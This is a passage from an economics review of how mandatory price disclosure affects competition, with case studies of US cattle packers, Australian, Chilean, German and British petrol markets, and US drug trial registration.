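| Average cooperative spell | 19 weeks | 20 weeks |
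| Average competitive spell | 37 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Share of weeks in the cooperative state | 34% | 58% |
| Packers' profit from market power, per animal | $0.88 | $2.59 |

Cooperative spells therefore became only slightly longer. Mainly, bidding wars ended sooner, as one would expect if better information helped packers see that their rivals had stopped bidding aggressively. The increase in profit is smaller than it looks, because the conference version of the study gives the earlier figure in 1992 dollars and the later one in 2001 dollars. After adjusting for inflation, profit a little more than doubled. Profit was also small relative to the price of an animal. Mathews and colleagues estimated that market power lowered cattle prices by 0.2 to 0.3 per cent in the later period.

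Cai and colleagues found the result surprising, because packers could already learn each other's bids by talking to feeders during the week. They say that mandatory reporting is probably not the only reason for the increase. Much else changed between the two periods. In 2003, for example, the discovery of mad cow disease closed the border to Canadian cattle and then export markets to American beef. One of the longest cooperative spells came in 2006, when the law had lapsed, but packers were still reporting voluntarily, so that spell does little to show whether the reports contributed to cooperation.

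It is also unclear whether the model measures coordination at all. Mathews and colleagues object that it assumes the cost of processing one more animal depends only on wages and energy prices. If costs rise as plants fill up, margins have to widen, and the wider margins will appear in the model as market power. The objection is too strong as stated, because the conference version does let costs vary with the number of cattle slaughtered, but it does so in a simple way that might not capture a steep rise near full capacity. The results give some reason for concern, since the market tended to enter the cooperative state in spring and summer, when demand for beef was strong, and when packers slaughtered more cattle than expected.

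### Results on the other side

Boyer and Brorsen (2013), in *Changes in Beef Packers' Market Power after the Livestock Mandatory Price Reporting*, reached the opposite conclusion with a simulation. Computer-controlled packers bid for cattle in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The cattle are worth about the same to every packer, but none knows exactly how much. Feeders gained whichever side became better informed. When packers were less uncertain about prices, they competed harder. The usual explanation is that the most optimistic bidder in such an auction tends to overpay, so bidders protect themselves by bidding lower, and they do this less when they know more. When feeders were less uncertain, they set more accurate minimum prices and turned down poor offers.

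An auction is closer to how packers buy cattle than the models most earlier theorists used, in which firms choose quantities. Those models had produced both answers, depending partly on whether the packers started with equally good information. But a simulation only works out the consequences of its bidding rules, so it cannot show that real packers competed harder after 2001, just as wider margins cannot show that reporting caused them to coordinate. Brorsen also co-wrote the USDA review, which describes the auction model as more realistic. The review also includes a trading game played by people at Oklahoma State University, in which giving packers more public information raised the prices they paid.

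Mathews and colleagues ran their own tests of price discovery, the process by which new information gets into prices. They compared the cash market, where traders buy animals for prompt delivery, with the futures market, where they agree on a price for later delivery. Before 2001, cash prices adjusted to futures prices, but futures prices hardly responded to cash prices. Under mandatory reporting, the cash market contributed an estimated 2 to 4 per cent of price discovery for cattle and about a third for pigs between 2002 and 2013. Reporting may have given futures traders useful news about the cash market, although Mathews and colleagues do not rule out other causes.

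They found no such change among people who trade cattle and beef. The prices of steers, two grades of beef and by-products affected each other in much the same way before and after the law. Differences as large as those between the two periods would arise by chance about 17 per cent of the time. The test had only 118 weeks of data from before the law, so it could have missed a modest change, and the researchers say their methods cannot test for market power. The simplest explanation is still that traders on both sides already knew most of what the reports contained.

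If so, the reports probably did not cause much of the rise in packers' profits, and probably did little to improve feeders' bargaining power. The evidence that profits rose is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why.

### Whether averages can hide enough

The law requires the department to protect the identity of the firms that report. At first, the department could publish a figure only if at least three reporting entities contributed to it and none accounted for 60 per cent or more of the volume. This rule worked badly in a market with few buyers. The USDA Agricultural Marketing Service's *Livestock Mandatory Reporting* (2001) shows that the agency had to withhold 703 of 2,376 daily cattle and pig reports between 2 April and 14 June 2001.

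In August 2001 the agency switched to a looser rule based on the previous 60 days. At least three entities must have supplied data at least half the time, none may have supplied more than 70 per cent of the data, and none may have been the only source more than 20 per cent of the time. Fewer than 2 per cent of all the reports, published and withheld, would have failed this test. However, a particular day's figure can now come from one packer. The agency relies on readers not knowing when this has happened, so it keeps the number of contributors secret.

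However, a packer knows its own purchases. Suppose it buys 600 cattle at $70 per hundredweight, and the report then shows 1,000 similar cattle at an average of $71. The other 400 must have sold for an average of $72.50, so at least one rival is bidding well above $70. If the packer bought nothing that morning, the whole report covers its rivals' purchases. The packer still has to find out which rival is bidding more, but the feeders who received the bids may be happy to tell it.

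Packers may be able to hold bids down without knowing which firm has raised its bid. In the theory that Cai and colleagues draw on, each packer watches only the market price. If the price rises above the level consistent with restraint, all of them bid aggressively for a while, and the prospect of that costly period discourages any of them from setting it off. Average prices are a less precise signal of cheating, because an unexpected shortage of cattle can also raise them and start a bidding war when no packer has cheated. Coordination then breaks down more often and is less profitable, but it can survive. Hiding firms' identities therefore does more to prevent retaliation against a particular firm than to prevent packers from holding bids down together.

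Formula pricing gives packers another reason to bid low, and averaging does not remove it. Negotiated purchases fell from more than 60 per cent of cattle sales in 2004 to less than 30 per cent in 2014, mostly because formulas replaced them. For example, a packer that accounts for a quarter of the negotiated trade might buy 300 cattle by negotiation and 600 under formulas tied to the published average. If it raised its bid by $1 a head, it would pay $300 more for the negotiated cattle. It would also raise the average by 25 cents, and so pay $150 more for the formula cattle. The link to the published average therefore makes the higher bid 50 per cent more expensive, even if packers do not coordinate. Combining more packers in each figure would weaken the effect, but four firms handle about 70 per cent of the cattle, so there are few others to add.

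## Petrol in Perth and Melbourne: how sellers learned to follow each other

The studies of concrete and cattle inferred coordination from average prices or margins. In Perth, Western Australia, a disclosure law put every petrol station's daily price online, so researchers could watch one company change its behaviour and see which others followed. In Melbourne, several of the same companies exchanged prices through a private service that drivers could not use. The competition regulator got one of them to leave the service in 2016, and prices went up.

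### The FuelWatch rule

The state government started FuelWatch in January 2001. By 2 pm each day, petrol companies had to send it each station's price for the next day, and at 2.30 pm it published them all on a website. Stations had to charge those prices for 24 hours from 6 am. Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, estimate that 10 to 15 per cent of shoppers used the website on any given day.

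Under the timetable, a seller that cut its price had exactly one day's advantage. Its rivals learned of the cut half an hour after the deadline, too late to match it the next day but in time for the day after. With a response this fast and the monthly discount factor of 0.95 from the earlier example, more than 500 equal firms could keep from undercutting each other. Perth had four large firms: BP with 22 per cent of the stations, Caltex with 16 per cent, and the supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths with 16 and 14 per cent. Conditions for policing prices were close to ideal from 2001, but the sellers did not start making full use of them until 2009.

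### BP's Wednesdays

Byrne and de Roos collected 1.6 million daily prices from 687 stations, covering 2001 to the start of 2015. Prices moved in cycles. Most stations would raise their prices by about 11 cents a litre, then undercut each other day by day until prices were close to wholesale. One seller then had to raise its price first and lose customers until the others followed. Before April 2009, the increases fell on various days of the week, and a cycle could last from one to five weeks.

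BP was usually the first to raise prices. When an oil price shock interrupted the cycle in 2008, BP restarted it the following April by raising prices at all its stations on a Wednesday. Its rivals followed on Thursday, and this became a weekly pattern. In August Caltex began waiting until Friday, and BP's other rivals did the same. BP kept to Wednesdays for four months, although this left its prices 10 to 15 per cent above its rivals' for two days a week. In December it moved to Friday as well, and without a leader the cycle became unstable.

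In March 2010 BP skipped its Wednesday increase for one week and raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday instead. The next week Caltex, Woolworths and Coles all raised prices on Thursday, while BP went back to Wednesday, but at only some of its stations. Its rivals used the prices at those stations to decide how far to raise their own. In at least 90 per cent of weeks until August 2012, each rival's typical Thursday price was exactly the price BP's leading stations had set the day before.

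About ten weeks later, BP seems to have tested whether the others still needed the signal. It raised prices at 40 stations on Thursday without leading on Wednesday. Caltex also raised prices that day, but Coles and Woolworths waited until Friday, and BP resumed its Wednesday signal the following week. The next two times BP tried this, Coles and Woolworths moved on Thursday too. BP gradually used fewer leading stations, and in August 2012 it stopped leading. All the large sellers now raised their prices on the same day, although each had to file its prices before seeing the others'.

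### Two cents a day

BP also led the move to a fixed daily price cut of 2 cents, which it tried in 2009 and resumed in March 2010. By January 2012, between 67 and 94 per cent of each large company's stations were cutting prices by exactly that amount.

Together, the two habits let BP control the whole week's prices. If the margin is 14 cents on Thursday, six daily cuts of 2 cents bring it down to 2 cents by the next Wednesday, and the week's average is 8 cents. If it starts at 17 cents, every day's margin is 3 cents higher and the average is 11 cents. BP raised the margin at its leading stations from 14.2 to 17 cents between March 2010 and July 2012. Earlier, sellers had kept undercutting each other until their margins almost disappeared, so a bigger increase mostly led to a larger fall afterwards.

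The average margin in Perth rose from 4.85 cents before March 2010 to 10.01 cents afterwards. Margins were rising across Australia, so Byrne and de Roos also compared the change in Perth with the change in other Australian cities (a difference-in-differences estimate). Perth's margin rose by 3.49 cents more than the other cities' margins, or 64 per cent of its level just before the change. When they used a longer period before the change, the estimate fell to 1 cent, or 19 per cent. But the large petrol companies changed how they coordinated in the other cities at around the same time. If that raised margins there, the comparison understates the effect in Perth.

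Byrne and de Roos cannot rule out that the companies also talked by telephone. But if the companies had agreed on the plan in a call, they probably would not have needed three years of trial and error, including a test in which two of them failed to follow.

### What the law contributed

FuelWatch had been running for eight years when BP restarted the cycle, so publishing prices was clearly not enough to produce this kind of coordination. The case fits well with Green and colleagues' distinction between starting an arrangement and keeping it going. The law had largely solved the problem of detecting cheating, but the companies still had no common plan. BP supplied one, helped by its size and its willingness to lose sales while the others learned it.

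The law made BP's signals easier to read. Every rival could see a price change at 38 stations, wherever the stations were, and be sure the prices were real. From 2011 BP rotated the leading role among stations across the city, so that no single station got a reputation for being expensive. Rotating would have been harder if rivals had needed to drive past a station to notice its increase. The 24-hour rule also made leading more expensive, since BP could not withdraw an increase that nobody followed.

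The study does not estimate what petrol would have cost in Perth without FuelWatch. The companies also coordinated in cities without a disclosure law, so coordination did not require one.

### The private exchange in Melbourne

Melbourne had no such law. Its five largest petrol retailers, BP, Caltex, Coles, Woolworths and the convenience chain 7-Eleven, subscribed to a platform run by Informed Sources, a data company. They uploaded each station's price every 15 or 30 minutes and could see each other's prices in return. Consumers could not see this detailed data.

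A fast exchange of price data lets a company lose fewer sales when it proposes a price increase. It can raise the price at one remote station for a few hours and still be sure that its rivals have noticed. *Informed Sources and the Role of Platforms for Facilitating Anticompetitive Communication* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with prices from Sydney, where the same five companies dominated the market, because the Melbourne data are confidential. In April 2017, Woolworths raised three stations to 137.9 cents. Caltex matched that price at one station and later tried 133.9 cents at another. Two days after the first signal, BP raised 16 stations to 137.9 cents and one to 139.9. Woolworths and Caltex followed within two hours at 139.9 cents, and hundreds of stations ended up at that price.

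The Sydney prices came from FuelCheck, a government platform that drivers could also use, so public access to the data did not stop the signalling. *Negotiating Coordination*, a 2026 study of hourly petrol prices, describes a five-year shift to this kind of signalling, with repeated price wars during that time. The shift raised margins by 30 per cent and led to a federal antitrust case.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the national competition regulator, sued Informed Sources and the five retailers in August 2014. It alleged that the retailers could use the service as a "near real-time communication device" to propose price increases and punish any that did not follow. The parties settled in December 2015. Informed Sources agreed to offer its data to third parties such as app developers on reasonable commercial terms, and Coles agreed to leave the platform when its contract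 expired in April 2016. The regulator's chairman called Coles's departure "an extremely positive step towards increasing competition".

Neither part of the settlement worked as the regulator had hoped. No app developer took up the data. From the day Coles stopped uploading its prices, Informed Sources sent people to record them by hand, at 75 stations a day at first and 98 by mid-June. The other four retailers could therefore still see most of Coles's prices once a day and each other's at least every half hour, but Coles could no longer see theirs in detail.

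### Why it can pay not to know

Suppose two petrol companies each have half the customers and earn a margin of 8 cents. In the standard model, a company's most profitable margin is halfway between 8 cents and its rival's margin. If one company raises its margin to 12 cents, the other does best at 10. But the first would then cut its margin to 9, the second to 8.5, and so on until both were back at 8.

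If the first company cannot see its rival's price, it does not make that next cut. The rival knows this and can stay at 10 cents, since undercutting by 2 cents will not set off a price war. The rival then has 62.5 per cent of the customers. Per litre sold in the whole market, its profit rises from 4 cents to 6.25, while the uninformed company's rises from 4 to 4.5. Drivers pay more at either one. Economists use the term "commitment" for cases like this, where a company benefits from being unable to change its price, provided that its rivals know it can't.

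This also suggests why no retailer had left the platform voluntarily. Each would have preferred somebody else to go.

### What happened to prices

*Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) tests this explanation and finds that competition weakened after Coles left. In their 2023 draft of the article, the researchers compared daily prices at Melbourne stations from May 2015 to December 2017. Because Melbourne prices also moved in cycles, they compared margins at the same stage of the cycle before and after Coles left, adjusting for wholesale costs and the time of year. Margins rose by an average of 5.9 cents a litre at Coles and 3.4 cents at the other four.

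Coles also changed its prices less often. Its stations now typically made 0.5 price cuts in the first tenth of a cycle, down from 1.7. The other retailers cut as often as before, but by slightly less each time early in the cycle. This difference is the best evidence for the commitment explanation, because a general weakening of competition would not obviously have slowed only the company that had lost its data.

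| Seller | Margin with Coles on the platform (cents a litre) | Margin with Coles off it (cents a litre) | Change in estimated daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coles | 7.80 | 11.77 | +4% |
| BP | 8.13 | 10.05 | +51% |
| Caltex | 7.09 | 8.14 | +54% |
| Woolworths | 7.06 | 7.97 | +38% |
| 7-Eleven | 6.96 | 7.81 | +49% |
| Smaller sellers | 2.99 | 4.55 | +77% |

These margins give more weight to stations and days with higher sales, which makes them lower than simple averages. They also cover only ten months on each side of the change and are not adjusted for the stage of the cycle, so the increases differ from the estimates above. Coles gained little overall because it lost customers. In an industry survey, the share of Melbourne respondents who usually bought from Coles fell from 44 per cent in 2015 to 30 per cent in 2017. The draft estimates the extra profit for all sellers at about A$33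 million a year, or A$24 for each household with a car.

The profit figures are much less certain than the prices. The survey had only 180 respondents in Melbourne in the first year and 165 in the second, and the researchers had to use a model to estimate each station's sales. The price comparison is also limited, because Coles left the platform nationwide. Its prices changed in Sydney as well, which rules out a cause peculiar to Melbourne but not some other nationwide change. Perth would be a useful comparison, since Coles could still see every price there through FuelWatch. Coles's prices also began to diverge in March 2016, a month before its contract ended, perhaps because it lost access to the data before it had to stop supplying its own. Even so, the change was abrupt and lasted through 2018. Some of the researchers had worked for the two sides in the case, Byrne and Marx for the regulator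 and de Roos for 7-Eleven.

### Removing one firm or two

The regulator had also hoped that Coles's departure would disrupt the regular price increases. In a follow-up, *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2024) found that it did not. The market took an average of 5.57 days to complete an increase before Coles left and 5.60 days afterwards. After leaving, Coles became the usual leader of the increases. It had the most stations raising prices early in nine of 16 increases, compared with one of 11 while it was on the platform. Coles could raise its prices without monitoring its rivals because it knew they were still watching what it charged.

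Removing two large retailers might have worked better, because neither could count on the other to notice its price increase. Suppose each earns 4 a day if neither raises its price and 8 if both do. If only one does, it earns nothing and the other earns 6. A retailer that thinks its rival is equally likely to raise its price or wait can expect 4 from raising its own and 5 from waiting, so it waits. If raising its price alone earned it 2 instead of nothing, the two choices would be equally good. The remedy therefore depends on drivers quickly leaving an expensive station. It is also untested, and in the model both retailers might still raise their prices.

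The two parts of the actual settlement could have worked against each other. Publishing prices can make fuel cheaper, as Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2026) found in Germany, and well-informed drivers would have made it more expensive for a seller to raise its price first. But if an app had published all the Melbourne data, Coles could have used it to see its rivals' prices again. Byrne and colleagues suggest that a government could instead collect the prices and tell drivers where and when to buy, without publishing the full data.

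## Petrol in Chile and Germany: when buyers gain from the same rule

In Melbourne, drivers could not see the detailed prices that the petrol companies exchanged. Chile in 2012 and Germany in 2013 made stations report every price change within minutes, and anyone could see the prices online. Stations' margins then rose in Chile, while fuel prices fell in Germany.

### Chile, one group of regions at a time

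Chilean stations had 15 minutes to enter a new price on a government website after changing it at the pump. The website opened on 1 March 2012 for only the region around Santiago, the capital, and the government added the rest of the country in stages by July. Luco (2018), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, used this staggered start to estimate the website's effect. A change in the oil price affects every city at once, so if margins rise in a city when it joins the website but not in cities still waiting, the website is a more likely cause than the oil price.

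Luco had margins for stations in six cities, which he took from a consumer agency's survey.

| Month in 2012 | Surveyed cities joining the website | Surveyed cities still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| March | Santiago | Valparaíso, Rancagua, Talca, Punta Arenas, Concepción |
| April | Valparaíso, Rancagua, Talca | Punta Arenas, Concepción |
| May | Punta Arenas | Concepción |
| June | Concepción | None |

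The estimate depends mainly on the first three months, because from June the survey had no city left for comparison. But margins across the areas had moved together before March, and as far as Luco could tell, the government chose the order for technical reasons.

Luco found that the website raised margins by 6.5 pesos a litre, or about 9 per cent. Leaving out any one city gave estimates of 8 to 11 per cent. Most of the rise had happened by August 2012, so it took Chilean sellers months, compared with years in Perth. Margins rose by similar amounts at all four main brands, which suggests a shared cause rather than one company's new pricing policy. Luco also found that the rise was not explained by a merger, common ownership of stations or advertising of the stations' other services.

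### Where drivers searched

Margins rose by about 12 per cent in the poorest areas and fell by about 4 per cent in the richest. To find out why, Luco used data from a smartphone app that recorded where people were when they looked up fuel prices. People searched more in richer areas. Margins increased with searching up to a certain point, then decreased.

Luco explains this with a model similar to the detection-lag model. Stations can watch each other's prices as soon as the website opens, which makes undercutting less profitable. Drivers take longer to start using the website, so margins rise until enough of them compare prices to make undercutting worthwhile again.

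The app data fit this account but cannot prove it. They don't distinguish drivers looking for cheap petrol from station managers checking on rivals, and managers' searches might help explain why a little searching went with higher margins. When Luco included the search data, the income effect hardly changed in size but lost its statistical significance. He concludes from this that searching mattered and income did not, but the income effect may only have become harder to measure.

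A driver who went to the cheapest station within one kilometre, instead of choosing at random, saved an average of 1.8 pesos a litre. The saving was 5.4 pesos within three kilometres and 8.5 within five. Since the average margin had risen by 6.5 pesos, a driver who used to choose at random would typically have had to search beyond three kilometres to save more than that. Luco estimates that the average station earned about $27,000 more in 2013 because of the website.

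### Germany: two fuels at the same station

The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, concluded in 2011 that petrol stations competed too little because drivers knew too little about prices. According to the Bundeskartellamt's *Market Transparency Unit for Fuels*, companies have had to report price changes "in real time" since 31 August 2013. The authority passes the prices on to apps and websites. Developers get the data free if they show it to consumers, and 44 apps and websites were doing so within a year, according to Montag, an economist who studied the law with two colleagues.

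*When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2026) compares German stations with French ones, whose prices had been online since 2007. A 2023 draft of the article, *Whom to Inform about Prices?*, gives the most weight to French stations whose prices had moved like German prices before the law. The German prices from before the law come from 17 million reports that drivers had sent to a price-comparison app. Some stations may have reported their own prices when these were low, which would make the earlier prices look too low and the estimated fall smaller than the true one.

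| | Petrol | Diesel |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance driven per car each year | 11,000 km | 20,500 km |
| Estimated fall in price after the law | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Estimated fall in margin at 5 pm | About 3 cents a litre | About 2 cents a litre |

These effects are large compared with gross margins, which averaged about 11 cents a litre before the law. But the prices are from 5 pm, when most drivers fill up, and the effect over a whole day was probably smaller.

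The same stations sell both fuels, so differences between stations cannot explain why petrol prices fell further than diesel prices. Diesel drivers, however, cover almost twice the distance that petrol drivers do and have more to gain from finding a cheap station. Before the law, they sent the app 64 per cent more price reports per car than petrol drivers did. Montag and colleagues treat this as a sign that diesel drivers were already better informed. The measure is indirect because a driver can look up prices without reporting any.

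They use a simple model to explain why prior knowledge matters. Suppose that drivers who don't compare prices choose a station at random and will pay a margin of up to 20 cents, while informed drivers all go to the cheapest station. A station can always charge the full 20 cents and sell only to its share of the uninformed drivers. Competition for the informed drivers keeps it from earning more profit than that, so the average margin across all drivers is 20 cents times the uninformed share.

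If 15 per cent of drivers already know the prices, the average margin is 17 cents. An app that reaches a random fifth of drivers informs another 17 per cent of all drivers, and the margin falls by 3.4 cents. If 30 per cent already know the prices, the app informs only another 14 per cent, because more of the people it reaches are already informed, and the margin falls by 2.8 cents.

The model assumes that stations always know each other's prices, so it cannot show what happens when disclosure informs stations as well as buyers. The assumption was nearly true in Germany, where even before the law the big oil companies made their stations check local competitors' prices several times a day and report them to head office.

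In Germany, prices fell most where a station had several competitors and least where it had none within five kilometres. Average prices in local markets also fell more than the lowest prices, because the more expensive brands made larger cuts. Drivers who never compared prices therefore gained more than those who looked for the lowest price. In Chile, by contrast, the poorest areas, where people searched less, lost most.

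### Publicity and its limits

The effect in Germany was largest in January 2014 and then settled between 1 and 2 per cent for both fuels. Google searches for fuel-price apps stayed high until mid-January. The timing suggests that prices responded to how many drivers were paying attention, although people kept using the apps after the publicity faded.

In April 2014 Radio Arabella in Munich began announcing the cheapest filling stations in its area several times a day. The 585 filling stations within its reach then cut petrol prices by 0.2 per cent and diesel prices by 0.5 per cent relative to other Bavarian stations. Similar reports by Extra-Radio, near the Czech border, had no measurable effect. Montag and colleagues had expected this, because fuel was about 20 cents a litre cheaper across the border and drivers looking for low prices could already buy it there.

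The Munich result suggests that publicity can add only slightly to the effect of a disclosure law. It fits the researchers' theory less well than the main result does, because diesel prices fell more than petrol prices even though diesel drivers should have had less to learn.

### Why an earlier study found higher prices in Germany

Some of the first researchers to study the German law concluded the opposite. Dewenter, Heimeshoff and Lüth (2017), in *The impact of the market transparency unit for fuels on gasoline prices*, compared Germany with other European countries and found that petrol and diesel prices had both risen.

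In *Germany's Market Transparency Unit for Fuels*, Horvath (2019) found instead that margins on petrol fell by 1 to 2 cents a litre, or 20 to 25 per cent. He followed 6,384 German stations for less than a year and also compared Germany with 18 other eurozone countries from 2012 to 2014. He suggests that Dewenter and colleagues got a different result because they studied a much longer period, in which the markets they compared may have changed for other reasons.

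The choice of comparison group seems to matter at least as much as the number of years studied. *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets* (Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter, 2025) used data from 2005 to 2018 and found that German prices fell by 2 to 3 cents, particularly in the long term. It weighted the comparison group to match German prices before the law, as Montag and colleagues did. The earlier finding of a rise is less persuasive now that Dewenter, who co-wrote that study, has also co-written one that found a fall. The findings still differ on timing, since Montag and colleagues found that the effect shrank after the first few months.

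Jürgen Doetsch, who manages a German company with 100 stations, told a 2026 conference that the law had not reduced margins, according to Forecourt Trader, a British trade magazine. His experience is useful evidence of how stations behave, but a manager cannot easily tell what margins would have been without the law. He also said that stations used to change their prices twice a day and now do so 20 times or more, often with automated systems that follow their rivals. Some of these systems had reacted to prices listed for stations that had closed.

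### Comparisons that reach buyers who don't search

In a second case, prices fell after Israel made supermarkets publish them online. According to Luco's summary of Ater and Rigbi's study, differences between prices shrank sharply and quickly, but price levels fell only several months later.

Montag and colleagues report that Ater and Rigbi trace the stronger competition to low-price chains, which used price comparisons to make their advertising more credible. The disclosure law made these comparisons possible. Most shoppers won't check the price of a whole trolley of groceries at every chain, and they have little reason to believe a chain that simply calls itself the cheapest. Media reports and adverts that compare the compulsory price data can inform them without any searching. A cheap chain also has a reason to spread this information, since it gains customers when shoppers learn that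 its prices are lower.

Signs can work in a similar way, letting drivers compare prices without installing an app. On Italian motorways, margins fell by 20 per cent after signs began showing the prices of nearby stations, according to a study that Luco cites.

### Showing only the cheaper half

Governments can also choose which prices to publish. Austria shows the public only the cheaper half of stations. Suppose six stations serve a town and a website lists the three cheapest. Drivers who rely on the website cannot see the fourth, but it may get onto the list by cutting its price by a cent. If the website listed all six, the same cut would only move the station up one place.

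The drawback is that drivers see fewer prices. Someone who lives next to the fourth-cheapest station cannot tell from the website whether its petrol costs one cent or ten cents more than the third-cheapest station's. Rivals also have less to monitor because the rule keeps the most expensive stations' prices out of the public data, although they can still read the signs.

There is little evidence that the incentive to get onto the list lowers prices. Bernhardt and colleagues found that the transparency measures Austria introduced after a 2011 law on the timing of price changes eventually raised petrol prices, cancelling out an initial fall.

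### One price rise a day

The 2011 law lets Austrian stations raise their prices only once a day. It restricts when sellers can raise prices rather than requiring them to disclose information. Perth's FuelWatch did both by publishing the next day's prices and fixing them for 24 hours.

Germany added a timing rule to its disclosure law on 1 April 2026. Stations may raise prices only at noon but can cut them at any time. Prices had been rising and falling seven or eight times a day. Drivers had often complained that the price had changed by the time they reached the station, according to *Tackling High Fuel Prices* (Rengier and Preetz, 2026).

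Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, compared margins at about 15,000 German stations in the two weeks before and after the rule took effect. Petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre. They found no clear effect on diesel, whose margins had swung by as much as 20 cents in the weeks before the rule. Prices became more predictable, with the lowest between about 7 am and noon and the highest from noon to 4 pm, so drivers who could fill up in the morning could plan to buy when petrol was cheaper.

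Margins are probably higher partly because a station can cut its noon price within minutes if it is too high but must wait a day to raise it if it is too low. This gives every station a reason to start high. Stations can also expect all their rivals to raise prices at the same moment, which makes raising their own less risky.

These results are preliminary. The rule began everywhere in Germany at once, and the researchers had no comparison group. A war with Iran had pushed up oil prices since the end of February, and Easter fell in the first week of the new rule. The effect on petrol peaked at about 8 cents that week before settling just below 6. If the increase was real, the timing rule is a more likely cause than disclosure, because German drivers and stations could already see every price before 1 April.

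Austria's longer experience is also inconclusive. Becker, Pfeifer and Schweikert estimated how Austrian prices would have moved without the 2011 law. Jung and colleagues cite that study among the evidence showing no clear effect on average prices, but Bernhardt and colleagues found that the law made petrol cheaper at first.

### Britain's Fuel Finder

The United Kingdom launched a similar disclosure scheme in 2026. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Fuel Finder* (2026) describes a service that collects live prices and shares them with drivers through other companies' apps and websites. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Fuel Finder*, reports that about 8,300 stations must submit price changes within 30 minutes and the data go to Google Maps and Waze. Many drivers already use these apps for directions, so they may see fuel prices without looking for them.

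The first evidence is more about compliance than competition. In *Fuel Finder fail*, Jervis described a July 2026 analysis which suggested that hundreds of stations were breaking the reporting rules. The following month, Jervis reported in *Petrol station prices aren't rising, but they're slow at passing on savings* that retailers were slow to pass on lower wholesale costs. That might be a sign of weak competition, but it doesn't show whether competition would have been even weaker without the scheme.

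A before-and-after comparison would be of little use, because changes in the oil price could easily hide an effect as small as that of the German law, which lowered petrol prices by only about 4 cents a litre. *Petrol prices fall 16p in November in biggest monthly drop on record* (Young, 2026) reports that petrol prices fell by 16p a litre in November 2026, the largest monthly fall since the motoring organisation RAC's records began in 2000. They were still higher than before the Iran conflict. Researchers will need a comparison group, such as stations in a country that did not change its rules.

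### Who learns something new

These cases support estimating two things before passing a disclosure law: how many buyers will learn something new and act on it, and how much rivals will learn that they did not already know. In Germany, many drivers were poorly informed, and the large sellers already tracked each other's prices. In the Danish concrete market, sellers learned about previously secret discounts, while builders received figures that were three months old.

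The evidence is better for the part of the test that concerns buyers. In Chile, stations everywhere gained the same view of their rivals' prices, but margins fell only where drivers searched a lot. In Germany, the same stations cut their prices more for the customers who had known less. Neither study compares sellers who had watched each other closely with sellers who had not, so the importance of what rivals already knew has to be judged by comparing countries and industries that also differ in other ways. Luco did not measure how well Chilean companies tracked each other before 2012. They could already read the signs at nearby stations, so the website may have helped the large brands most, because they could now follow a whole city at once.

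A regulator can investigate both questions before the law takes effect by surveying buyers and asking sellers how they monitor competitors, but the answers may change afterwards. German drivers were most interested in the first few months, whereas Perth's petrol companies took about twelve years to learn to coordinate fully through FuelWatch. An evaluation after one year could therefore take place while buyers are most attentive and before sellers have learned to coordinate.

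## Drug trials: when competing firms must disclose their research

A petrol company that sees a rival's price mainly has to decide whether to match it, but a drug company that sees a rival's research can copy the idea, try to reach the market first, or drop a similar project because the rival's has failed. American law has required companies to disclose much of this research since 2007, and economists have studied how rivals react.

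### What a trial entry reveals

New drugs usually go through three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 mainly checks safety, in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 is the first real test of whether the drug works, typically in several hundred patients. Phase 3 is meant to confirm the result in up to 3,000. About a third of the projects that start phase 2 reach phase 3, and about one in six wins approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator.

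The government opened a public register of trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 made registration compulsory for most drug trials from phase 2 onwards. As Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024) explain in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, a company must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. It must post summary results, including harmful side effects, within a year of completing the trial, but can get up to two more years in some cases connected with a new drug's approval.

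The 2007 Act left out many of the results that rivals would most like to see. In *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues point out that the Act did not require companies to post results for drugs the FDA never approved, a group that includes most failures. A later regulation, the Final Rule, extended the requirement to these drugs for trials completed on or after 18 January 2017. It also required companies to post each trial's full protocol, the detailed plan of the trial.

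A register entry shows which drug a company is testing, for which disease and since when. Patents and scientific papers usually reveal the drug's mechanism (which molecule in the body it acts on, and how). The protocol for lumicitabine, a drug for a respiratory virus, also sets out the scientific background, the hypothesis, the measures of success and the reasons for the trial's design. The register logs changes to each entry, so a rival can see when a company added hospitals to a trial and judge how fast the company is moving. Models of AI races examine this kind of information.

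### When a rival's drug fails

In spring 2018, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a drug with the same mechanism, citing epacadostat's failure. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of another such drug, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, separates two effects of the news that a rival's drug has failed. The failure leaves more of the market to everyone else, but it also suggests that drugs with the same mechanism may not work. Suppose a company must spend another $60 million to finish a trial of a drug with a 30 per cent chance of success. If successful, the drug would be worth $300 million if it shared the market with a rival, or $500 million alone. The table shows how different failures might change the company's decision, next to the changes that Krieger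 measured in real projects.

| Rival drug that fails | Chance of success (example) | Expected value (example) | Decision (example) | Measured change in the rate of dropping projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | $90 million | Continue | – |
| Same disease, different mechanism | 30% | $150 million | Continue | No clear change |
| Different disease, same mechanism | 22% | $66 million | Just continue | +17% |
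| Same disease, same mechanism | 10% | $50 million | Stop | +109% |

Krieger followed 10,639 phase 2 projects between 1997 and 2014, counting each use of a drug against a disease as a project. He compared projects in the six months or so after a rival's failure with projects of the same age, for the same group of diseases, whose companies had received no such news. Companies dropped an average of 1.2 per cent of projects each quarter, so an increase of 109 per cent raises the rate to roughly 2.5 per cent, and most projects continued even after the closest rival's failure.

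The benefit of losing a competitor appeared only in less crowded markets, where companies were more likely to continue developing their own drugs after a competitor's drug with a different mechanism failed. Companies with drugs in phase 3 did not react to competitors' phase 2 failures, presumably because they already had better evidence of their own.

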